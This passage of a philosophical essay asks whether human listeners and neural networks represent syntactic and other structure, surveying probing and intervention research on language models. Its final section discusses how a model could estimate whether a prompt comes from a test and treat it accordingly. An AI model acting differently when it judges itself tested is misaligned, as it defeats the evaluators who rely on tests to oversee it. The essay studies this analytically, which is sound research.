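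In *Psychosyntax*, Pereplyotchik (2017) argues that this can't be right. One of his targets is simple association, which traditionally links things that occur close together. People can say "John phoned Mary up" but not "John divorced Mary up", so "up" depends on "phoned" even though "Mary" comes between them. Related parts of a sentence can be much farther apart than this.

Devitt illustrates rigid behaviour with an often-told story about a wasp. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of its burrow, leaves it there and goes in to look around. If someone keeps moving the cricket a little way off, the wasp will drag it back and go in to look around over and over. Pereplyotchik points out that listeners have no such fixed response to an adjective. They attach "red" to different parts of the sentence in "The wall is red" and "Red, she painted it!" Their response depends on what they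 have already heard and what comes next.

Pereplyotchik also compares recognising an adjective with recognising an uncle. Nothing about a man's appearance makes him an uncle. To treat him as one, we have to remember that he has a brother or sister with a child. Similarly, the clues that a word is an adjective may have come several words earlier, so the listener must have stored them.

This shows that listeners need memory, but memory doesn't require representation. The lamp with the pull cord also responds according to what happened earlier, and so do bacteria. Pereplyotchik has a better argument, based on cases in which a listener reinterprets a sentence partway through. When people hear "Janet knows the student", they normally take "the student" to be the object of "knows". If the sentence continues with "is working", they have to reinterpret "the student" as the subject of a new clause.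 The sound of "the student" hasn't changed, so he thinks we can describe the revision only by saying that the listener first represents the words as an object and then as a subject.

Pereplyotchik holds that a state must do more than store something to count as a representation. Very different stimuli must be able to lead to the same state, as when a listener takes both "the boy" and "an angry ostrich" to be noun phrases, and the same stimulus must be able to lead to different states at different times. The states must also work together and be capable of error. He concludes that "responding to a word as an adjective" either describes a brute causal process that can't explain what listeners do, or is just another way of saying "representing it as an adjective".

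However, all adjectives might put the listener into the same kind of state, whose effects depend on her other states, without that state being about adjectives. This would be like calling Ruth's state "state 41" instead of saying it represents a crumpled shirt. Pereplyotchik's evidence counts strongly against simple associations, but it doesn't rule out a system with rich internal structure and no content.

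### Structure without content

The linguist David Adger defends a view of this kind. He holds that minds build noun phrases and clauses, and that these structures don't represent anything. This is nearly the reverse of Rey's view, which is that minds contain representations of noun phrases and clauses, but the noun phrases and clauses themselves don't exist. Adger says that when linguists use the word "representation", they usually just mean a structure. He traces this use to a 1955 manuscript by Noam Chomsky, who founded the approach to grammar that both Adger and Rey adopt. Earlier linguists had used symbols to represent features of utterances. Chomsky kept the word "representation" but used it for structures that a grammar generates independently of any utterance.

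On this view a noun phrase is a state of someone's brain, which linguists describe in abstract terms because nobody yet knows the physical details. Chemists similarly described hydrogen and oxygen before physicists could explain how atoms bond. Two hydrogen atoms joined to an oxygen atom are not *about* water, and Adger thinks a noun phrase is not about anything either.

He shows how this would explain a WhyNot, "Which woman did you wonder when left?" The listener connects the sounds with words in her memory. The stored word "wonder" has places for a subject and a clause, so she starts to build a structure with both. "Which woman" belongs at the front of the sentence, but it is also the subject of "left", inside the later clause. Her grammar lets a phrase link across a clause boundary only through the clause's edge, which "when" already occupies. She therefore can't build a structure for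 these words in this order, and the sentence sounds wrong to her.

This explanation does not mention what her states are about. In much the same way, a bracket checker that uses a pile of plates rejects an unmatched bracket when there is no plate left to remove.

Adger appeals to transducers to connect the grammar with sound. He cites a 2013 study of premature babies by Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues. Language areas in the babies' brains responded strongly to the difference between [b] and [g], which is acoustically very slight, but not to the much larger difference between male and female voices. Rats showed the opposite pattern. Adger infers that human brains have an innate device that turns sound into the features that make up phonemes.

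This is good evidence that babies detect a subtle physical difference, but such a device couldn't determine whether a speaker meant "lad" or "lab" before "broke". Adger allows for further computation between the sound's features and the stored word, and that computation must account for most of how listeners identify the word. His view therefore requires only that the computations can run without content, not that every grammatical property has a transducer.

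Adger also accuses Rey of assuming what he wants to prove. Rey invokes representation to connect the brain with properties that can't act on it. But if a noun phrase is itself a brain state, it can act on other brain states, and no such connection is needed. Rey replies that people hear words as coming from the speaker's mouth and not as features of anybody's brain. This is true, but it describes how speech seems to a listener, and the states of her grammar might be quite different. She could have a contentless structure for "left" and also a belief, with content, that the speaker said "left". Adger says his claim is narrow and doesn't extend to thoughts about Zeus or Chomsky.

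In reply to the argument from the common coin, Collins agrees that people hear and say the same words, but he thinks this may result from how the systems are connected instead of explaining the connection. In grammar, words and phrases form a hierarchy, whereas speech puts them one after another. The linguist Richard Kayne proposed a procedure that derives word order from the words' positions in the hierarchy. If he is right, the grammar needn't contain word order and the speech system needn't contain the hierarchy, just as a traveller can change pounds into kroner without a coin that belongs to both currencies. Collins adds that some features of syntax play no part in recognising speech, so at best the two systems would have only some features in common.

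For Collins, content is then only a "gloss" on the procedures, in Egan's sense. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* explains this with the vision scientist David Marr's account of how we see edges. An early stage of vision calculates how sharply the light changes across the image. This calculation is defined independently of where it takes place, and it could also be useful in hearing. We say its results represent edges because we want to know how it helps people see.

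Egan imagines a planet where light behaves differently, so that an identical device responds to shadows instead of edges and still helps its owners see. A textbook for both planets would have to say that the device represents "edgedows", a made-up category that includes edges and shadows. The mathematics would be the same, but readers would find the book much harder to use. Egan concludes that the choice of content depends partly on what readers want explained.

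Her position differs from Adger's. She objects to the idea, which she finds in Chomsky, that a representation need not represent anything, because all sorts of states inside an intelligent system would then count as representations. She also thinks that a computational theory gives states one kind of content, mathematical content. The inputs to Marr's device, for example, stand for numbers whatever environment it is in. She leaves content about edges or verbs out of the theory proper.

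### What does content add?

Rey could answer these critics by giving up the search for anything outside the mind that fixes content. The word "and" seems to get its meaning from the inferences it allows, such as from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". Similarly, perhaps a state represents something as a verb only because of how it interacts with other states in the listener's grammar.

Dupre thinks that this solves one problem by creating another. If a state represents a verb only because of its internal role, then describing that role already explains everything the state does, and calling the state a representation adds nothing. Dupre compares it to a "third wheel". Anyone who finds phrase structure inside a language model can expect the same objection.

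Dupre also concedes that the view that does without representation has trouble with models on which listeners test hypotheses about what they are hearing. Suppose someone hears "la–", then a closing of the lips, then "broke the glass". From the conversation so far, she gives "lad" a probability of 0.9 and "lab" a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that before "broke", speakers close their lips at the end of "lad" 60 per cent of the time and at the end of "lab" always. By Bayes' rule, she should now give "lad" a probability of (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.84.

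If the next word is "dropped", speakers have no reason to close their lips early, and they might do it only 1 per cent of the time. The comparison is now between 0.009 and 0.1, and the probability of "lad" falls to about 0.08. The same closing of the lips therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on the next word. To get this right, a listener needs to keep the word she is considering separate from the sound it would produce. She can suppose that the word ends in /d/ and still expect that, before "broke", it will often end in a sound like /b/.

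A critic can describe this process too without attributing content to it, although it is natural to say that such a hypothesis is about something and that the sound is evidence for it. Adger says that listeners consider and reject stored words as they work through a sentence. In "The old man the boats", they first pick the noun "man", then find that the rest of the sentence doesn't fit and that they need the verb. The critic can reply that a locksmith also tries keys and puts back the ones that don't fit, although the keys aren't about the lock.

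A better case for content comes from a mistake that nobody notices. Suppose the speaker did say "The lab broke the glass", but the listener heard "lad" and the conversation moved on. The listener's brain worked normally, and no later word failed to fit. Yet she is wrong about what the speaker said, and she will blame a boy for something he didn't do. If the speaker had said "lad" and made exactly the same sound, the listener would have been in the same state, with the same internal role, and she would have been right.

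To distinguish these two cases, we have to compare her state with the word the speaker meant, which is outside her. Saying what the state is about therefore adds to a description of its internal role by explaining why the conversation failed, although it doesn't explain how her brain got from the sound to "lad". Egan could accept this and say that it belongs to the gloss, since on her view a device misrepresents only relative to a task, such as understanding what someone has said. But if we want to know why people misunderstand each other, the comparison with the speaker is part of the explanation, not a convenience for readers.

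This defence of representation differs slightly from the one Rey wanted, because whether the listener is wrong depends on the speaker's intention, which exists even if words don't. That brings the view closer to Barber's, on which the speaker's intention determines which sentence she has uttered. Rey also says that listeners reconstruct what the speaker intended to utter. He can add that the word she intended doesn't exist, just as someone can intend to catch a unicorn although there are none, but the listener's success no longer depends on whether the word exists.

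The defence also works less well for WhyNots. When someone rejects "Who did stories about terrify Mary?", there needn't be a speaker whose intention she could get wrong. If her grammar can't build a structure for the sentence, the sentence is ungrammatical for her, and Adger's explanation of her reaction seems complete. She might misjudge a long sentence that her grammar allows but her memory can't cope with, but that would be a mistaken belief about her grammar and wouldn't show that the grammar itself represents anything. So WhyNots are excellent evidence that people are sensitive to grammatical structure, but mishearing "lab" as "lad" is better evidence that they represent what they hear.

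## Do neural networks represent the structure of their inputs?

Researchers can stop an artificial neural network halfway through "The lab broke the glass", record its exact internal state, change one part of that state and let the network carry on. Nobody can do this with a human listener. The case for representation in people rests mostly on what would best explain their behaviour, but with networks we can also examine the internal states themselves.

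A language model receives text as a list of numbers, each identifying a token, which is a word or part of a word. If "key" is number 1,067 and "keys" is number 8,214, nothing about the numbers shows that one word is the plural of the other. The network replaces each number with a vector, a list of numbers it learned in training, and a series of layers then revises the vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, components called attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. Researchers can record the vectors at any layer.

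Being a plural noun is arguably a local property for such a network. The network always receives "keys" as the same token, so it could use a simple look-up to determine that the word is plural. Being the subject of a verb is a relational property. The verb agrees with "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and with "cabinet" in "The cabinet for the keys is missing", although the token for "keys" is the same in both.

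### What a probe can learn by itself

To find out whether a network encodes parts of speech, researchers run it on sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. They record the vector for each word, train a small classifier (the probe) to predict the label from the vector, and test the probe on new sentences. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a probe's success sets a lower bound on the mutual information between the vectors and the property. A probe that predicts the labels well enough therefore shows that the network encodes the property.

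But the probe, rather than the network, may have learned much of the mapping from words to parts of speech. The vectors usually contain enough information to identify each word, so a flexible probe could memorise that "table" is generally a noun and "arrive" a verb, even if nothing in the vectors grouped the nouns together.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can memorise labels. They gave each word a random label from the same set of 45 as the real labels, so that "table" might always have label 17 and "arrive" label 3. A probe can learn these random labels only by memorising them word by word. They then compared each probe's accuracy on real and random labels, using the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

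| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real labels but differ on the random ones. The second memorises so well that its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real labels is little evidence about ELMo. Comparing accuracy on real and random labels can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the difference between real and random labels was larger on the second, at 31.4 points. The probe may have done better on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

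Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74 per cent on random labels, which would suggest that it memorises well, although other tests had suggested that it learned very little by itself. The random labels depend on the word, and the vectors encode which word they belong to, so success on a control task may partly reflect what the network encodes.

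### What an intervention adds

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for the method, because probing depends on what a state correlates with and not on what the state does later in the network. Harding therefore proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activity represents a property:

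1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for a given input.

A probe tests the first criterion. To test the second, we change the vector so that no plausible probe can still read the property from it, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, we may have made its output worse, but we haven't removed the information that the subject is singular.

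The change must also leave other information intact. If erasing the subject's number also disrupts information about the sentence's structure, the model may make errors because it can no longer identify which noun is the subject. One way to limit such side effects is to alter the vector along a single direction. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which covers subject-verb agreement in six language models, does this by reflecting the vector about its average along that direction. If the average value is 2 and the current value is 5, the new value is −1, and the vector's components at right angles to that direction stay the same.

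For the third criterion, Harding imagines a network that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". The network may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we shift the vector towards what probes classify as a noun, again leaving everything else unchanged. If the network now accepts the sentence, the original vector misrepresented "waltzes".

These tests are ideals, since nobody can try every probe or check every other property, and Harding accepts that the evidence for representation comes in degrees. Interventions also need controls, because a powerful enough intervention might make a network produce any output. As a control, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the same sentences with arbitrary words as the target output. An intervention that targets the mechanism the network uses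 for agreement shouldn't be able to produce those words. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) compares interventions on the attention heads that link verbs to their subjects with the same interventions on other heads.

A state can pass the test for use without standing in for anything. Removing a gun's firing pin or cutting the current in the ticket machine would also change the output in the expected way. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, shares Ramsey's worry that people who study networks call any link between input and output a representation. Yetman's own conditions require the information to enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists when circumstances change slightly. The behaviour doesn't have to succeed. For example, someone who always reads a map upside down will reliably get lost but is still using a map.

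### From syntax trees to verbs

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog near the trees barks", "dog" links to "barks", "near" to "dog" and "trees" to "near". "Trees" is next to "barks" in the sentence but three links away from it in the tree, while "dog" is one link away.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in a network's vectors. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words, their probe learns a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, such that

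|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of links between the words.

Joining the words so that the total distance is as short as possible then gives a tree. According to *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), this method recovered 82.5 per cent of the links from the best layer of BERT, a 2018 transformer, and 77.0 per cent from the first layer of ELMo. It didn't find such trees in simpler baselines, so the networks seem to have added something that encodes the structure.

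It is less clear that language models rely on the syntactic structure that probes find in them. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that syntax probes get worse at linking a verb to its subject as more phrases come between them. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared probe results with how well models handled difficult sentences. For most models, the two disagreed in roughly 40 to 60 per cent of cases, about as often as two coin tosses would. Either the models don't use the syntax trees for these sentences, or they read them differently from the probes.

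Interventions give better evidence about simpler properties. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks the activity of a small model, Pythia-70m, into features, which are patterns that each occur only in certain contexts. One feature on the subject noun affects whether the following verb is singular or plural. Removing it weakened the model's tendency to produce one form of the verb, and adding it to nouns that normally lack it strengthened that tendency. So the model uses the feature to make verbs agree, though this is much simpler than using a whole tree.

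Researchers have also run interventions using sentences like those behind the WhyNots. "I know that she saw" needs an object, whereas "I know what she saw" can end there, because "what" fills the gap. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) reports that models use partly shared structure to handle different constructions of this kind. This is some evidence that they treat gaps as a general kind and haven't just memorised each construction.

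### A board that the network never receives

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A black disc placed on move 5 might turn white on move 12 and black again on move 21. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the legal moves depend on the whole board and not on any simple feature of the last move.

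*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer that receives only a list of Othello moves and predicts the next one. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), it has eight layers and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was never given the rules or a picture of the board, but more than 99 per cent of the moves it predicts are legal.

The memory argument doesn't show that a transformer predicting Othello moves must keep track of the board. An ant has to store its position because its earlier steps are gone, but a transformer can consult the whole list of moves and could work out the legal ones afresh each time. Finding out whether it tracks the board therefore requires examining its internal activity. A probe with a hidden layer could read the colour of the disc on each square from that activity very accurately. When experimenters altered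 the activity so that the probe read a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on that board.

This second step matters because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probe's result to hearing an unseen caller name legal moves, and then finding two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game. The grid doesn't show that the caller consults the seeds, because the caller might work from memory and lay them out for fun. To find out, we move a seed and listen for whether the next call changes.

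Linear probes did badly in the original study, which suggested that the network encoded the board in some complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler explanation. The network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, not as black or white. Since the players alternate, the same pattern of activity means black on one move and white on the next, so no linear probe for black could work throughout the game. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" did work, and the researchers could change the network's moves by adding a vector to its activity. A probe's failure may therefore mean only that it was trained to detect the wrong property.

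Later work raised doubts about how the network works out the state of the board. A 2024 study by jylin04 and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT relies on many separate rules of thumb, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) searches for neurons that follow such rules. One rule might be that if the opponent has just played in a corner, and my disc is next to it with another of the opponent's discs just beyond, then my disc now belongs to the opponent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a network with one layer. One layer allows only one round of passing information between moves, so such a network can hardly be replaying the game disc by disc.

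The board can still be a representation even if a collection of local rules produces it. Whether it is one depends on what the rest of the system does with the result, as with the planimeter in the gardening robot. The rules matter more for how far the network's sensitivity extends, because the network may fail on an unusual position that none of them covers.

### Beliefs about a hidden cause

An Othello transcript determines the board position, but other inputs leave their cause uncertain. Suppose a street trader tosses either a fair coin or one that lands heads nine times in ten, and after each toss there is a one in ten chance that he secretly swaps them. An onlooker who initially thinks the two coins equally likely sees one head. By Bayes' rule, she should give the biased coin a probability of 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. The possible swap lowers this to 0.61 for the next toss, so she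 should expect another head with a probability of about 0.75.

The probabilities she gives to the two coins make up her belief state. With three hidden possibilities, we can draw a belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one possibility. Each new observation moves the point, and for some sources the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

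*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained transformers to predict the output of such sources. The researchers worked out the ideal belief state for each input and looked for a linear map from the network's final activity to the triangle. The mapped activity closely reproduced the fractal. A linear map can only stretch, squash, turn and shift its input, so the pattern must have come from the network rather than the map. The match was also closer when the predictions were better.

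This is excellent evidence of encoding but weaker evidence of use, because longer training could produce both a closer match and better predictions. To test for use, we could move the activity to another point in the triangle and see whether the network's predictions fit the new belief. Even if they did, the network might represent the hidden causes without representing any probability, as the visual system does on Rescorla's account.

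### Counting characters in a line

The fullest account of a non-local quantity inside a large language model concerns line breaks. Much of the text that models train on has lines of limited width, so to predict the next token, a model must also predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their examples, lines hold 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum".

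The model receives tokens without their lengths and has no direct information about the page layout. To tell whether the next word fits on the line, it has to add up the characters since the last line break, estimate the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the word's length. Claude could do this for every width tested from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line. The character count is a running total much like the ant's, and it can't be determined from any single token.

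A linear probe could predict the count from the activity after an early layer with an R² of 0.985. The counts lie along a curve that winds through six dimensions, rather like a coiled spring, but the probe misleadingly suggested a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues say they first tried to understand the task by probing and made little progress, because they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't keep separately.

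Two experiments tested whether the model uses this representation. Erasing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, while erasing six random dimensions did not have this effect. Replacing the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

The model first estimates the character count from the number of tokens. Some early attention heads in effect multiply that number by the average token length, about four characters, and adjust the result for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Five heads in the first layer predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers raise it to 0.97.

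Other heads compare the count with the line width. One responds about equally when 5 or 17 characters remain, so it couldn't control the line breaks alone. Several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the edge can together distinguish all the distances.

This understanding let Gurnee and colleagues design an illusion. In files that list changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where it may make sense to restart the count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to "@@". When the researchers put "@@" into the example about aluminum without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They also tried 180 other pairs of characters, and most had only a moderate effect. The pairs that disrupted the prediction most generally came from code and tended to draw the counting heads' attention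 away from the line break.

The model seems to be like the ant on stilts. Its mechanism works as usual, but an unusual situation leads it to the wrong total, and it acts on that total. This fits Harding's third criterion well. We could complete the case by inserting "@@", restoring the internal count to its true value, and checking whether the line break returns.

A language model can encode a count more neatly without using it better to place line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) retrained a model in two ways, once on the line-breaking task and once to make its activity follow an ideal spring-shaped curve. The second version matched the curve better, with an R² of 0.93 against 0.73, but it misplaced line breaks by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 4.6 for the version trained on the task.

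### Planets without gravity

Good performance is an even poorer guide to what is inside a network. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with simulated planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted later positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

They then asked whether it had picked up the law behind the orbits. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

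F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. So doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers trained the network further on examples of forces and searched for the formula that best described its answers. For one sample of solar systems the formula was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all equally strange. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

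The test is somewhat harsh on the network. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its own mass has very little effect on its path. A network trained only to predict paths gains little accuracy by encoding a planet's mass, and without the mass it can't compute the force. But the missing mass can't fully explain the failure, because the positions determine the distance, and the network still didn't use distance in anything like the right way. Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing about forces, because he knew that orbits were ellipses. The network may have learned something similar, or a collection of separate regularities that happen to work for orbits.

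Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello. They gave every board a random yes-or-no label and trained networks on a few examples. A network that represents the board should give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers when the boards differ. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had not improved the first ability and had weakened the second.

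The trained networks tended to treat boards that allow the same next moves alike. When reconstructing a board, some got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This test measures something different from the earlier experiments on OthelloGPT, so the results need not conflict. Those experiments changed the encoded board and showed that the network uses it to choose moves, while the new test shows that a network doesn't readily use the board when it learns something else. The networks also differed, since the top prediction of those in the new test was legal only about 90 per cent of the time.

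A simpler task hints at why transformers do badly here. The input is a series of steps left or right along a row of five positions, and the network must predict which steps are possible. A transformer's predictions were always legal, but it scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the two measures. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A transformer can go back over its earlier steps, but an LSTM, like the ant, can't, so it has to carry forward whatever it will need.

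*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the general reason why a network's success reveals so little about its internal states. We can split any network into a part that turns the input into an internal state and a part that turns that state into the output. Two networks can then produce the same output for every input while their internal states differ. For example, one network could report whether a string has an odd number of 1s by switching between two states, like the lamp with the pull cord, while another could store the full count and check whether it is odd. We couldn't tell them apart by any test score. Richens and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, because the world model they extract depends only on what the agent would do.

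We have to examine a network's internal states to find out which ones produce its success. A probe can show that a state encodes the property, and an intervention can show that the network uses it.

### How Rey, Adger and Egan could read the same result

Suppose we find a feature in a neural network that encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and removing the feature makes the network write "is" where it had written "are". Rey, Adger and Egan could all accept this result and still disagree about whether the feature represents anything.

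Rey would probably say that neural networks represent the structure of their inputs. He would argue that no token has the property of being a subject, so a network that responds to subjects must represent them. His principle gives less support for saying the same about being plural, because the network could look that up from the token. A network might also let us test his idea that a state gets its content from the use that explains its other uses. We could train one copy of a network without the unclear cases and another without the clear ones, and see which responses remain.

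Adger could say that the feature is part of a structure inside the network and isn't about anything. Removing it affects the verb because parts of a structure affect one another, just as taking a plate off the pile changes what the bracket checker does. The experiment with "waltzes" looks harder for him to explain, since it seems to show that a state was wrong. But he could say that the network built the wrong structure, as people do when they first hear "The old man the boats", and that the experimenters replaced it with another. So he could still deny that the network's states have content, even if an intervention met all of Harding's conditions.

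For line breaking, Egan's theory proper would describe a curve in six dimensions and a rotation that lines it up with another curve. Similar curves turn up in networks for dates and colours, so the geometry itself is not about characters. We call the curve a character count because we want to know how the model breaks lines. This fits how Gurnee and colleagues worked, since they understood what many of the features did only after testing them on text whose line widths they controlled.

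Egan can also say that the count after "@@" is wrong only relative to a task we have in mind. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, raises the similar worry that any language model that predicts the next token well makes no mistake by its own standard, whatever we take its states to be about. But a model that miscounts a line also predicts the wrong next token. Its training penalised that error, so the standard by which the count is wrong here doesn't depend only on our interests.

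## When the input does not settle the property: truth and being tested

Some relational or non-local properties depend only on the input. The text a language model has received determines whether there is room on a line for "aluminum", the list of moves determines the state of an Othello board, and the words of a sentence determine whether its verb agrees with its subject.

The input alone may not settle whether a statement is true or whether the model is being tested. The truth of "The museum is closed today" depends on whether the museum is in fact closed. A chemistry question may or may not be part of a test, depending on who sent it and why, since the same question could come from a student or from a researcher scoring the answers.

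### Identical inputs

Let f(x) be anything we could measure in a network that has received the input x, such as an internal state or the probabilities it gives to possible replies. Then:

- If x₁ = x₂, then f(x₁) = f(x₂).
- So if x₁ comes from a test and x₂ doesn't, f(x) is still the same for both.

The argument assumes that the trained network is the same in both cases, starts in the same state and has no other input, such as a web search. If the network picks its words at random, the two replies may differ, but only by chance.

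The network can still estimate the property. Suppose a model receives "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" 1,000 times, 300 of them in tests. It does best by treating the question as real use every time, which is right 700 times. If 950 out of 1,000 copies of a multiple-choice question come from tests, it should treat that question as a test. A model that treats both questions this way is right 1,650 times out of 2,000, although it never distinguishes two identical prompts.

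For truth, the network can also draw on stored knowledge. Nothing in the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" shows that it is true, but the training text contained evidence that it is. If Paris had been in Spain, people would have written different things about it, and training would have produced a different network. So a network can be sensitive to facts that people wrote about before its training ended. But if the tallest building in a town was the church until someone built a taller hotel last week, the network will still treat "The tallest building is the church" as true.

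### Directions for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded the activity of LLaMA-2 language models at the full stop of simple true and false statements. They subtracted the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction in the space of possible activity. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

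The probes do not seem to have been responding to how probable the text was. Probable negated statements tend to be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark then added the truth direction to the model's activity while it labelled translations as true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, the best direction for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. The direction for probable text scored 0.70, even though it was a poor guide to truth elsewhere. This may be because truth and probability nearly always go together in these translations, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open.

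### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that an earlier kind of probe stayed fairly accurate when the topic changed but not when statements were negated. Probes trained on topics such as animals and cities were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. When the researchers added the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

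They also tried a method that doesn't need statements labelled as true or false. It searches for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as they should if exactly one is true. The probes usually met this requirement by detecting which statement contained a negation, and their accuracy was between 50 and 57 per cent.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced the problem with negation through the layers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. From the fourth layer, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on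 new statements of the same form. On negated statements, its AUROC was near 0 until about the tenth layer. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

A likely explanation is that the early layers encode whether the city and the country belong together, which is a good proxy for truth unless the statement contains "not". *Represented but misread* (2026) found the same reversal in two models that had been through only the first stage of training, and it disappeared after developers trained them further on example answers. However, a different probe could read the truth of the negated statements from every model's activity, including some models that answered badly. Those models encoded the truth of the statements but didn't use it in their answers.

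Whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends on the layer and the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the model matters more than the type of probe. If so, Levinstein and Herrmann's results are partly due to the model they used.

In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, a probe trained on statements about whether two cities are both in a given country scored only 0.57 on statements that require counting how many of five cities are in a country. A probe trained on the counting statements themselves scored 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

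### Truth, belief or common opinion?

Suppose a direction separates true from false statements and the model uses it. We could say the direction is about whether statements are true, whether the model takes them to be true, or whether people commonly assert them. Marks and Tegmark admit that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple statements. Levinstein and Herrmann list further possibilities, such as "true and easy to verify online", and point out that requiring logical consistency doesn't rule them out. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both add up to 1, just as the probabilities that it is true and that it isn't true do.

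We can separate truth from common opinion by choosing statements on which they disagree, such as a false one that people often repeat ("Goldfish forget everything within seconds") or a true one that perhaps nobody had ever written down ("4,817 + 2,395 = 7,212"). Poulis and colleagues provide some evidence of the second kind. They trained a probe on single calculations with numbers below 100, many of which people rarely write down. In a late layer, its average AUROC was 0.96 on plain, negated and paired statements about cities. This result would be hard to explain if the probe's direction tracked only what people commonly say. The direction also can't simply track whether the end of the sentence was predictable, because it would then fail on the negated statements.

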